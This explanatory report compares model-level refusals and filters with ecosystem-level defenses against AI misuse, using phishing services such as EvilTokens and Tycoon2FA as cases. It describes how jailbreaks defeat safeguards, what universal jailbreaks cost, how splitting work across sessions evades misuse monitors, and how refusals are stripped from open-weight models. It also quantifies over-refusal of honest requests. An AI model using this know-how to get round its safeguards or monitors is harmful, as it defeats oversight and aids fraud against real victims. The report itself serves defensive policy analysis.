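# Ecosystem-level defenses versus model-level refusals for curbing AI misuse

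## What are the two kinds of defense, and how does misuse reach a victim?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people, for example by defrauding them, breaking into their computers, making sexual images of them without their consent or, in extreme cases, building a biological weapon. It does not include accidents, where a system does damage that its user did not intend. Most misuse relies on ordinary abilities. A model that can write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice can also write a fake one, and Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a model will try to fulfil either request unless its developer takes special measures.

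The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal. The developer can also add filters, separate programs that check what the user typed or what the model wrote. Refusals and filters are both model-level safeguards because they act on one request or conversation at a time, with little information from outside it.

All this works best on a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which customers use over the internet without ever holding a copy. The strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are hosted. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public, so anyone can run it and alter it. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi are well-known Chinese examples. Anyone who downloads such a model can leave out the filters and retrain away the refusals with little loss of ability. Rescorla notes that uncensored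 versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available. A developer cannot take a model back after release. However, the attacker needs computers to run the model and gets somewhat weaker results, since the best open-weight models have tended to trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year.

A provider that hosts its model can also watch what each customer does over weeks or months, and then limit the account, close it or go to the police. This account-level enforcement falls between the two kinds of defense, because the provider carries it out, as with refusals, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgment of any single request. A tip from a bank, or a pattern across fifty accounts, can justify a ban even when every request looked innocent. Microsoft (2024) described an early version, promising steps such as disabling the accounts of state-backed hackers and criminal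 groups that it caught using its AI services. Account-level enforcement doesn't work for open-weight models, because people can run them without an account.

The other kind of defense, an ecosystem-level defense, is a measure outside the model, at a point the attacker has to pass to cause harm or profit from it. Examples include an email provider's spam filter and a bank's check on a new payee. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI ecosystem into seven stages at which lawmakers could step in, from chip makers to end users. Model developers are the fourth stage, and most ecosystem-level defenses would fall at the sixth, "complementary and enabling platforms". One of the paper's principles is that measures become less precise the further upstream they are applied. For example, a bank can hold one transfer, but a chip maker can hardly slow down fraudsters without slowing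 down everyone else.

### An AI-written phishing campaign from start to finish

Phishing means sending messages that impersonate someone the victim trusts, to get passwords, access or money. A typical example is an email that seems to come from the company's finance chief and asks for payment of an overdue bill (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). EvilTokens was a criminal service that sold the means to do this and used AI in nearly every part of the process. It was sold through the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*).

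Such a service first needs access to a model. EvilTokens used several. Microsoft credited OpenAI with an important part in the takedown and declined to name the other AI platforms involved. The provider of a hosted model can act at this step with a refusal, a filter or a ban. If the model is open-weight, almost the only company that can intervene is the one renting out the computers it runs on.

The attacker then needs the text of the email. EvilTokens customers sent emails on 44 themes, from invoices to file-sharing requests, using dozens of ready-made templates and an AI assistant that tailored the wording to the target. A model's refusal could help at this step, though a user can often disguise the request. Rescorla reproduces a known trick in which the user asks for help with a novel about a persuasive employee of a ticket company and ends up with a phishing email. Refusals also matter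 less than one might think because some frauds open with messages that safeguards won't catch and criminals can write without a model. In Microsoft's (2026) review of email threats from April to June, around 90 percent of the opening messages in business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a boss or supplier, were generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?"

The attacker next needs accounts to send from and a way past the spam filters. One campaign in Microsoft's review shows how easy this has become. On June 1, 2026, a single attacker reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours, first posing as sales executives who wanted lists of unpaid customer bills, then as chief executives who wanted their salary paid into a new bank account. A short Python script assembled the messages, and Amazon's bulk email service sent them from a Slovak web domain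 configured to pass the standard sender checks. Amazon, the domain registrar, or the recipients' email provider could have stopped this, but the email provider would have found it hard because the messages carried no link or attachment to scan.

Attackers used EvilTokens to get into victims' email accounts, and their messages did carry something. One of the service's most widely used tricks abused a sign-in method meant for devices such as televisions and printers, which can't handle an ordinary login. Normally the device shows a short code, and its owner types the code into a browser on another machine to approve the sign-in. The attacker started such a sign-in himself and sent the code to the victim under some pretext. When the victim typed it in, the attacker got into the account without seeing a password, and could stay there even after a password change. Either the company that runs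 the sign-in system or an employer's IT department could stop this step by switching the method off for people who don't need it. Much depends on whether the method is on by default.

Once inside the inbox, the customer used preset prompts to have the AI find discussions of wire transfers, pick out the organization's "money movers" and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft's investigators said this used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes. Model providers have another chance to act at this stage, and the email provider may notice an unusual session reading years of correspondence.

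The last step is cashing out. Somebody at the victim's firm approves a payment, and the money has to reach an account that the criminal controls and can empty. The paying bank can hold the transfer and call the customer, the receiving bank can refuse to open the account, and a cryptocurrency exchange can freeze the funds. Coinbase, one of the largest exchanges, helped with the EvilTokens takedown, as did the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Microsoft seized 50 websites under a court order and disabled 150 more domains, and London police arrested two men and later released them on bail. EvilTokens had been running since February 2026, and by September Microsoft had linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes.

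### What makes a step a chokepoint

Few criminals build all of these parts alone. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk from a seller who pays for internet addresses to hide behind, people to solve the "prove you are human" puzzles, and foreign SIM cards to pass phone verification. Other firms supply the web address and hosting, and another takes the customer's card payment and arranges delivery from the factory. The paper distinguishes profit centers, which bring victims' money into the system, from support centers, which sell services to other criminals. Buying services is efficient, but each purchase creates a dependency that others can disrupt.

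Some dependencies are much easier to break than others. A resource is a chokepoint only if many attackers need it, few suppliers provide it, and replacing it is slow or expensive. Many phishers want well-written text, but they can get it from many models or from an old template. They also need web addresses, but a new one costs only a few dollars. Card payment looks more promising as a chokepoint, and researchers have studied what happens when criminals lose access to it.

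A phishing kit can also be a temporary chokepoint. Tycoon2FA was a rented service that captured passwords and the digital tokens that keep a user signed in. CyberScoop reported that thousands of criminals used it and that by mid-2025 it accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. In March 2026, Microsoft worked with the European police agency Europol and other companies to disrupt its infrastructure. Microsoft (2026) argued that the effects could spread, because criminals combined Tycoon2FA with other illicit services for mass mailing, hosting and selling the access they gained. The kit lost Cloudflare's service, which had made its pages harder to scan and take down, and its operators fell back on Russian web addresses. By June, the volume of phishing linked to the kit had fallen 92 percent from its late-2025 average.

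However, earlier takedowns of two rival services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365, probably made Tycoon2FA more popular because their customers needed a replacement, according to Microsoft's (2026) technical account of how the kit worked. In October 2026, Microsoft went to court against three more phishing platforms, which had enabled over 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January, according to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026).

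### Displacement and net reduction

The idea of changing the attacker's surroundings is much older than AI. Criminologists call it situational crime prevention. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as reducing the opportunities for highly specific kinds of crime by changing the settings where they occur, so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. It does not try to reform offenders. Mostly shopkeepers, phone companies and transit managers carry it out, with the police in a lesser role. When New Jersey's phone network began to show the caller's number, obscene and annoying calls fell by about a quarter. Baggage screening at airports in the early 1970s contributed to a drop in hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists the standard methods,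 including steering locks and tamper-proof packaging. Clarke also reports failures, such as thieves learning to beat the early steering locks and residents propping open the security doors meant to protect them. He expects measures to have a limited life where the stakes are high, because determined offenders will keep testing them.

Critics of this approach have always objected that the offender will just go elsewhere. This is called displacement, in which an attacker blocked by a defense switches to another method, target, supplier or site. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of crime. A phisher who switches from email to phone calls, for example, has changed tactics.

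Defenders often fail to subtract displaced attacks when they count how many a defense has stopped. Suppose that criminals make 100 attacks a month on a company's service and a new defense stops 60 of them. If 45 then reappear elsewhere, 85 attacks still take place. The company may report in good faith that attacks on its service fell by 60 percent, although the total fell by only 15 percent. Even the 15 percent figure can mislead if the displaced attacks do more or less damage than the old ones did.

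Guerette reports a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, in which researchers looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26 percent of cases. In 27 percent they found the opposite, a drop in crime that spread beyond the area or offense the project had targeted. These figures measure how often each effect occurred, not how much crime moved or fell. They also come from settings such as housing estates and car parks, and may not carry over to online crime, because a phishing crew can register a new domain in minutes, while a burglar has to learn a new neighborhood.

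### Five measures for comparing defenses

Comparing a refusal with a bank's hold on a payment requires the same measures for both: how much misuse falls, how long the drop lasts, how much of it is misuse moving elsewhere, how much the defense burdens legitimate users, and whether it still works when the attacker changes models. The Tycoon2FA takedown is a useful test case for these measures because Microsoft published monthly figures.

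The 92 percent drop meant about 14 million fewer messages a month, a small fraction of the 2.4 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected in June alone. (Tycoon2FA's 62 percent share in 2025 went with a peak of some 30 million emails a month, so that share must refer to a narrower class of attack unless phishing as a whole grew about fiftyfold in a year.) The drop also took time. Volume fell only 15 percent in March and 22 percent in April, then 74 percent in May, so anyone who judged the takedown after six weeks would have been disappointed. The published series stops in June, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted a year.

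The evidence on whether attackers shifted to other services or channels after the Tycoon2FA takedown is mixed. No single service replaced Tycoon2FA at a similar scale, and phishing pages hidden behind human-verification puzzles, its specialty, became much rarer overall. Meanwhile, malicious calls over Microsoft Teams climbed to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. Attackers changing channels may explain part of the increase after the takedown, but it can't explain the increase before it. Weekly calls rose by roughly 80 percent during 2026, so they were already at more than five times the mid-2025 level in January, two months before the takedown.

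Closing a criminal service does almost no harm to honest people, since none of them are its customers. Most other defenses do affect honest people. A bank that holds suspicious transfers will hold some people's wages, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests will also refuse some legitimate ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

The two kinds of defense differ most when the attacker takes the last measure, changing models. A refusal protects people only while the attacker stays with the model that refuses. A stricter sign-in system works the same whether the lure came from GPT-6, a retrained copy of DeepSeek or a person. EvilTokens already ran on several models, so a ban by any one provider would probably have only inconvenienced its operators.

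## Can a model tell misuse from ordinary use?

EvilTokens customers wanted a model to write emails about overdue invoices, and honest bookkeepers want the same emails every day. If a model can't tell these requests apart, it will either help the criminal or refuse the bookkeeper, even if nobody tricks it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most misuse is like this.

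The first example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link or open an attachment. Nothing in that text is malicious, and colleagues send each other such emails all the time. The harmful part is on the web page behind the link or inside the attachment, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model. So a developer who wanted a model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails. The fake payroll requests of June 2026 fit the argument even better, since the only lie was about who had sent them. A real chief executive who had changed banks might write the same thing.

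Their other two examples are similar. They write that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist struggles instead with getting materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spreading the result. AI could help with some of this, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a bioterrorist. On disinformation, they cite research that found true but misleading information did 50 times more than false information to increase vaccine hesitancy on social media. A propagandist can ask a truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

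This problem exists even when no one tricks the model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers might one day block the tricks that get past refusals, but better training can't give a model information that only the attacker has. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses.

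They allow a few exceptions. Sexual material depicting children is harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can refuse without knowing the context, and they treat memorized copyrighted text similarly. They also listed sexual images of real people made without consent, but withdrew that example in a footnote after a reader objected, because a model can't determine whether the person pictured agreed and can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate imagery. They added that many developers reasonably do so, since a ban on nudes burdens users much less than a ban on emails.

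That footnote changes the argument, because a model that can't recognize misuse can still prevent it by refusing a whole category of requests. Whether this is sensible depends on how much legitimate use the category contains. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, argues in his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This is a fair criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's title, though their text already grants that training models to refuse has some use. The remaining disagreement is about how many categories a model can sensibly refuse outright, like intimate imagery, and how many have too much legitimate use for that, like email.

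Biology looks more like intimate imagery than their essay suggests. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) considered a deliberately crude rule that would make users verify themselves before asking anything about pathogens. He estimated from Anthropic's usage data that it would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. Bioengineering is a wider field than pathogens, but a developer can evidently be very cautious here without ruining its product. Anthropic has chosen to be cautious in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is meant to withhold content that would really help someone make a biological weapon, even from a person who is probably doing vaccine research.

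Kapoor and Narayanan put less weight on context in their more recent case against relying on models. They argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months, so restrictions on models gain little time. They would rather put the effort into steps such as screening synthetic biology orders. That argument would hold even if one company's model could judge every request perfectly.

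### Which requests reveal their purpose

Some users state what they want to do. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to use it to kill his sister. Real requests can be nearly as explicit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it declined.

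Other requests are for things with almost no honest use. IT Brew (2025) described accounts that tried to use ChatGPT to develop password stealers and ways to avoid detection. OpenAI reported that its models refused the requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate application.

But many criminal requests look like ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a gray zone of requests such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. One scam can include both these requests and more suspicious ones. A criminal network that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT to translate and generate conversations with its targets, and the scammers' messages often promised guaranteed returns or told the victim to keep the conversation secret. A model could learn to notice such promises. But OpenAI has also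 seen many people use its models to identify scams, so a request to translate a suspicious message could come from either the scammer or the victim.

EvilTokens was a similar mixture. Its invoice emails were unremarkable, but apart from an authorized security test, it is hard to think of an honest reason for its prompts for searching a stranger's inbox. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor list the steps of a phishing attack, from scanning social media profiles to exploiting accounts with harvested passwords, and argue that none is inherently malicious. That seems true of writing the email but not of using harvested passwords to get into accounts.

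For borderline requests, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude can say which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, because most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find elsewhere. It should decline some other tasks even if only one user in a million would do harm.

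A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let p be the share of senders who are malicious, H the harm that a refusal prevents for each of them, and B the benefit of an answer to each honest sender. Refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If one sender in 1,000 is malicious, H has to be more than 999 times B. Help with a biological weapon could easily meet that condition. Help with a phishing email probably doesn't, because H includes only the harm that the refusal prevents, and phishers have other ways to get the text.

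### A filter applied to a million email requests

When misuse is rare, a filter that can partly tell malicious requests from ordinary ones can still refuse more ordinary requests than malicious ones. Suppose people ask a model for 1,000,000 emails and 0.1 percent of the requests are malicious. A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest would block 950 malicious requests and 19,980 ordinary ones.

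| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 refusals are correct, or about 1 in 22. The filter isn't a bad one. Honest requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the honest ones produces far more refusals than a high success rate on the malicious ones. Statisticians call the 0.1 percent the base rate. If c is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches and w is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly refuses, then

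share of refusals that are correct = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

A larger share of refusals is correct when the wrongful refusal rate, w, is lower or when the base rate of malicious requests is higher. Wybitul gives a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5 percent for Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system from Anthropic, and at that rate about 1 refusal in 6 would be correct. With the original filter, correct refusals outnumber wrong ones once slightly more than 2 percent of requests are malicious. When 10 percent are malicious, 84 percent of refusals are correct. The share of malicious requests is presumably well above 2 percent among people who want password-stealing software, so a filter that would wrongly refuse thousands of people writing emails could work well there. This supports O'Keefe's view that the right place to intervene varies from case to case.

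### Whether more context solves the problem

A request for an email may be only a sentence long. An agent, a model that carries out a whole task by using tools and running programs, leaves a much longer record. Developers can use a separate program, called a monitor, to follow that record and flag possible misuse.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. In some of them, the user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rated a randomly chosen transcript of this kind as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 95 percent of the time.

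Monitors can also read the model's internal activity as it works. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one that detected 93.1 percent of harmful segments in cybersecurity work, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read only the text, with both set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions. The improvement is large, but if those rates applied where only 0.1 percent of sessions were malicious, about 1 flag in 55 would be correct. That might be tolerable if a flag led to a closer look, but not if it ended the session.

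The greater difficulty is that the attacker decides how much the model sees. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model may handle each step of an attack separately, with only the attacker's own code combining them. Experiments support this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard monitor caught essentially all attacks contained in one session but only about a fifth of those spread over several accounts. *Magnet* (2026) reports a similar weakness when one user spreads the work over many sessions.

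Hiding the purpose can make the model less useful to the attacker, though. For example, the inbox search that EvilTokens offered couldn't work unless the model was given the emails to read.

Memory, which lets a model draw on a user's earlier conversations, could supply some of the context that a single session lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better. They object that such access would violate least privilege, the security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires, and would create a new way to steal personal data. Wybitul adds that users can make up the context they type into a chat. He would rely instead on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity check or a biosafety certificate.

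### Why a whole account is easier to judge

A provider can judge some cases by looking at many requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into the model, because an account may contain hundreds of queries and human analysts can take their time reviewing them.

The email example shows how much the extra requests help. Suppose the million requests came from 50,000 accounts that sent 20 each, and 50 of these accounts sent all the malicious ones. The provider reviews any account with at least five flagged requests. The filter wrongly flags 2 percent of honest users' requests. If these errors are random, an honest account has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of five or more flags in 20 requests. The provider would therefore review about 2 honest accounts and practically all of the 50 malicious ones. Even if the filter flagged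 only 40 percent of the criminals' requests because the rest were innocuous, the provider would still review about 47 of the 50 malicious accounts.

In practice the errors are concentrated in certain honest accounts, because a security researcher or fraud investigator will trip the filter repeatedly. If 1 percent of honest accounts tripped it on a fifth of their requests, about 185 of them would also be flagged for review, and only about 1 reviewed account in 5 would be malicious. That is still much better than 1 in 22, and a small team can read 237 files but not 20,930. Because honest users can trip the filter so often, the provider shouldn't ban people automatically for doing so. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

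Some signs of misuse appear only across a series of requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for users who keep resubmitting a refused request with slight changes, and for sudden shifts in what a user seems to want. Anthropic counted 13,873 actions across 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 17 per account.

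Reviewers can also use evidence that never passes through the model. When OpenAI banned a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting, it noted that someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register one of the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how investigators searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics that the user associated with Chinese law enforcement had described. Investigators can also work backwards from a finished attack, such as a disinformation campaign that has already appeared on social media.

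Account review often comes too late to stop the first harmful answers, and a banned user can open another account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI labs that secretly collect Claude's answers to train their own models. Their prompt patterns distinguish them from ordinary customers, but one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Comparing activity across accounts helps somewhat. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that pooled weak signals from many accounts and caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard monitor, although its advantage shrank as honest traffic grew.

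A provider sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation and combine them with websites and social media accounts. Even a careful reviewer at one company may see only the translations an operation requested, while its fake profiles and payment requests are elsewhere.

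## How well do refusals hold against people determined to misuse a model?

Even when a developer can reasonably refuse a request from anyone, such as for help making a biological weapon, it still has to deal with users who expect the refusal and have a few hours to spend trying to get around it.

### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text and picks up abilities its developer doesn't want it to have. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou et al., 2026) describes two standard methods. In one, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal and trains the model to imitate these examples. In the other, called preference training, people compare answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and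 then scores far more answers than people could rate. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the raters preferred a refusal to bomb-making instructions, the model will refuse requests for them more often.

Newer models also reason about a written policy. OpenAI trains its models to think through how the company's rules apply to a request before answering. In principle, this helps with requests unlike any of the training examples, since a rule may still cover them.

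All three methods depend on the model applying what it learned to new cases. It may apply it too broadly and refuse harmless requests that look like the bad examples, or too narrowly and answer harmful ones that don't. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that training on examples and preferences mostly suppresses an ability without removing it. An attacker therefore only needs to find a situation in which the training fails to suppress it.

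Developers respond with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker searches for prompts that defeat the refusals and developers then train the model on them. This works best against attacks similar to those used in training. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, models trained this way often remain vulnerable to attacks that weren't included.

### How filters check the conversation

Because refusals can fail, the large developers add filters called classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks the response against OpenAI's rules to determine whether to block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they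 detect something suspicious, the answer stops appearing on the user's screen until another check finishes.

When the cybersecurity classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a forbidden use, the system passes the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with these classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The user still gets some help, so the classifiers withhold only Fable 5's additional capability.

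A filter gives the attacker a second obstacle, and OpenAI trains its filters separately from the model's refusals so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. A developer can also adjust a filter without retraining the model. But each filter covers only the subjects its developer built it for. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block phishing that delivers malware. Fraud and scams without malware, such as a fake invoice with no link or attachment, fall outside their scope, and other classifiers cover only some of what the cyber classifiers leave out.

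A filter can reliably block the responses it recognizes as forbidden, but it may fail to recognize some. OpenAI thinks any model of this type probably has some weakness that attackers can exploit across many forbidden requests. It says it aims to make that weakness take considerable time and effort to find.

### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious attacker needs more than one answer. OpenAI expects anyone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that slips through. A universal jailbreak would save an attacker with 30 questions from having to find a new trick for each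 one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacks the safeguards of leading models in cooperation with their developers. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models were nearly as accurate as similar models with no safeguards.

The time needed to get past refusals has risen a great deal. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours and required a new attack, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

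Biology is among the most heavily defended subjects, and defenses for other subjects improved more slowly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for this gap is that developers can block more biology requests without annoying many customers. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

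Cyber safeguards have since improved. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks that required the model to act over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

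More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. How much the company had spent on defenses mattered more. Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

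*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measured how much money it takes to jailbreak four leading models. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against them. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools could spend $58 to break xAI's Grok 4.5 across every subject tested, or $24 for hacking alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

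These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and doesn't learn from failures. A skilled person could do better, and on some models expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI used experts who adapted their attacks, so its record of breaking every system it tested is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break the two strongest models.

### Newer results, and what repeated attempts do to them

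GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted attack much better than its predecessor. OpenAI measured how often each model refused a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. The test left out the filters, so it measured only the models' own refusals.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
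| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The left-hand figures look worse than they are because the attackers designed the prompts to beat older models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognize particular attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in its training.

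A refusal rate of 91.5 percent still leaves room for a persistent user. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and attempts succeed or fail independently, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − rⁿ

With r at 0.915, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds passes 50 percent at the eighth attempt and reaches 90 percent at about the twenty-sixth. With the 98.2 percent rate for severe biology requests, the attacker needs 39 attempts for an even chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. An attacker may learn from each refusal, or may keep repeating an approach that will never work. For this reason OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over a conversation, and counted a success only if the model resisted every attempt. Astra again did better than earlier models.

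Repeated attempts also make misuse easier for the provider to notice. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to a stricter setting, where Astra refuses most ambiguous cybersecurity requests as well as clearly forbidden ones, and can suspend the account if the attempts continue. A refusal that fails on the eighth try may therefore still have been useful if the provider was tracking the earlier attempts.

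Four private firms attacked Astra with its safeguards on, and OpenAI told them more about what had triggered each block than an ordinary user would learn. None found a jailbreak that both broke the rules and left the model capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help attack software, and the company says it has added countermeasures.

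SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the safeguards blocked the right requests. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of severe biology requests, the model alone responded safely 99.8 percent of the time. The two sets aren't equivalent, and some of the answers SecureBio counted as failures may have carried little risk. But the difference is a good reason to ask who wrote the test before relying on a high refusal rate.

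### Why refusals work only on hosted models

These results depend on the provider running the model, because users can strip both refusals and filters from open-weight models. AISI notes that the developer also can't fix a weakness found later, because the copies are on other people's computers. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the ability. In October 2026, AISI reported on this method for open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering the data reduced the dangerous abilities while preserving the useful ones, but the protection didn't necessarily survive further training by a user. Developers of general-purpose models face an extra difficulty because the same basic biology supports both medicine and weapons. Siddiqui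 and colleagues warn that a model may also work out harmful information from harmless data.

### How long a refusal keeps an ability scarce

Refusals on the best hosted models can limit access to an ability only until open-weight models have it too. AISI's December 2025 report put the overall gap between hosted and open-weight models at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cybersecurity as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The cybersecurity gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

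OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills will appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because Astra was an unusually large advance. Astra solved 86 of 226 tests of breaking into real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could take less time if the gap keeps shrinking, or if another company offers an equally capable hosted model with weak safeguards.

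Hardware costs can extend the delay for some attackers. Rescorla notes that the strongest models need specialized hardware, while the cheapest run on an ordinary laptop. A well-funded gang can rent the hardware as soon as a suitable open-weight model appears, but a teenager working alone may have to wait for a smaller version.

That wait is also getting shorter. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that Astra's cost per solved challenge was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text. AISI says the cost of developing a model with a given ability level has historically fallen quickly. As it falls, more organizations can build such a model, including some that won't add safeguards.

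Refusing a task that only frontier models can do probably delays a capable attacker by around half a year, and one with little money or skill somewhat longer. For older abilities, such as writing a phishing email, refusals cause almost no delay.

Anthropic uses this idea in a proposed scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The assessment starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the rating is 0 and the assessment ends. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

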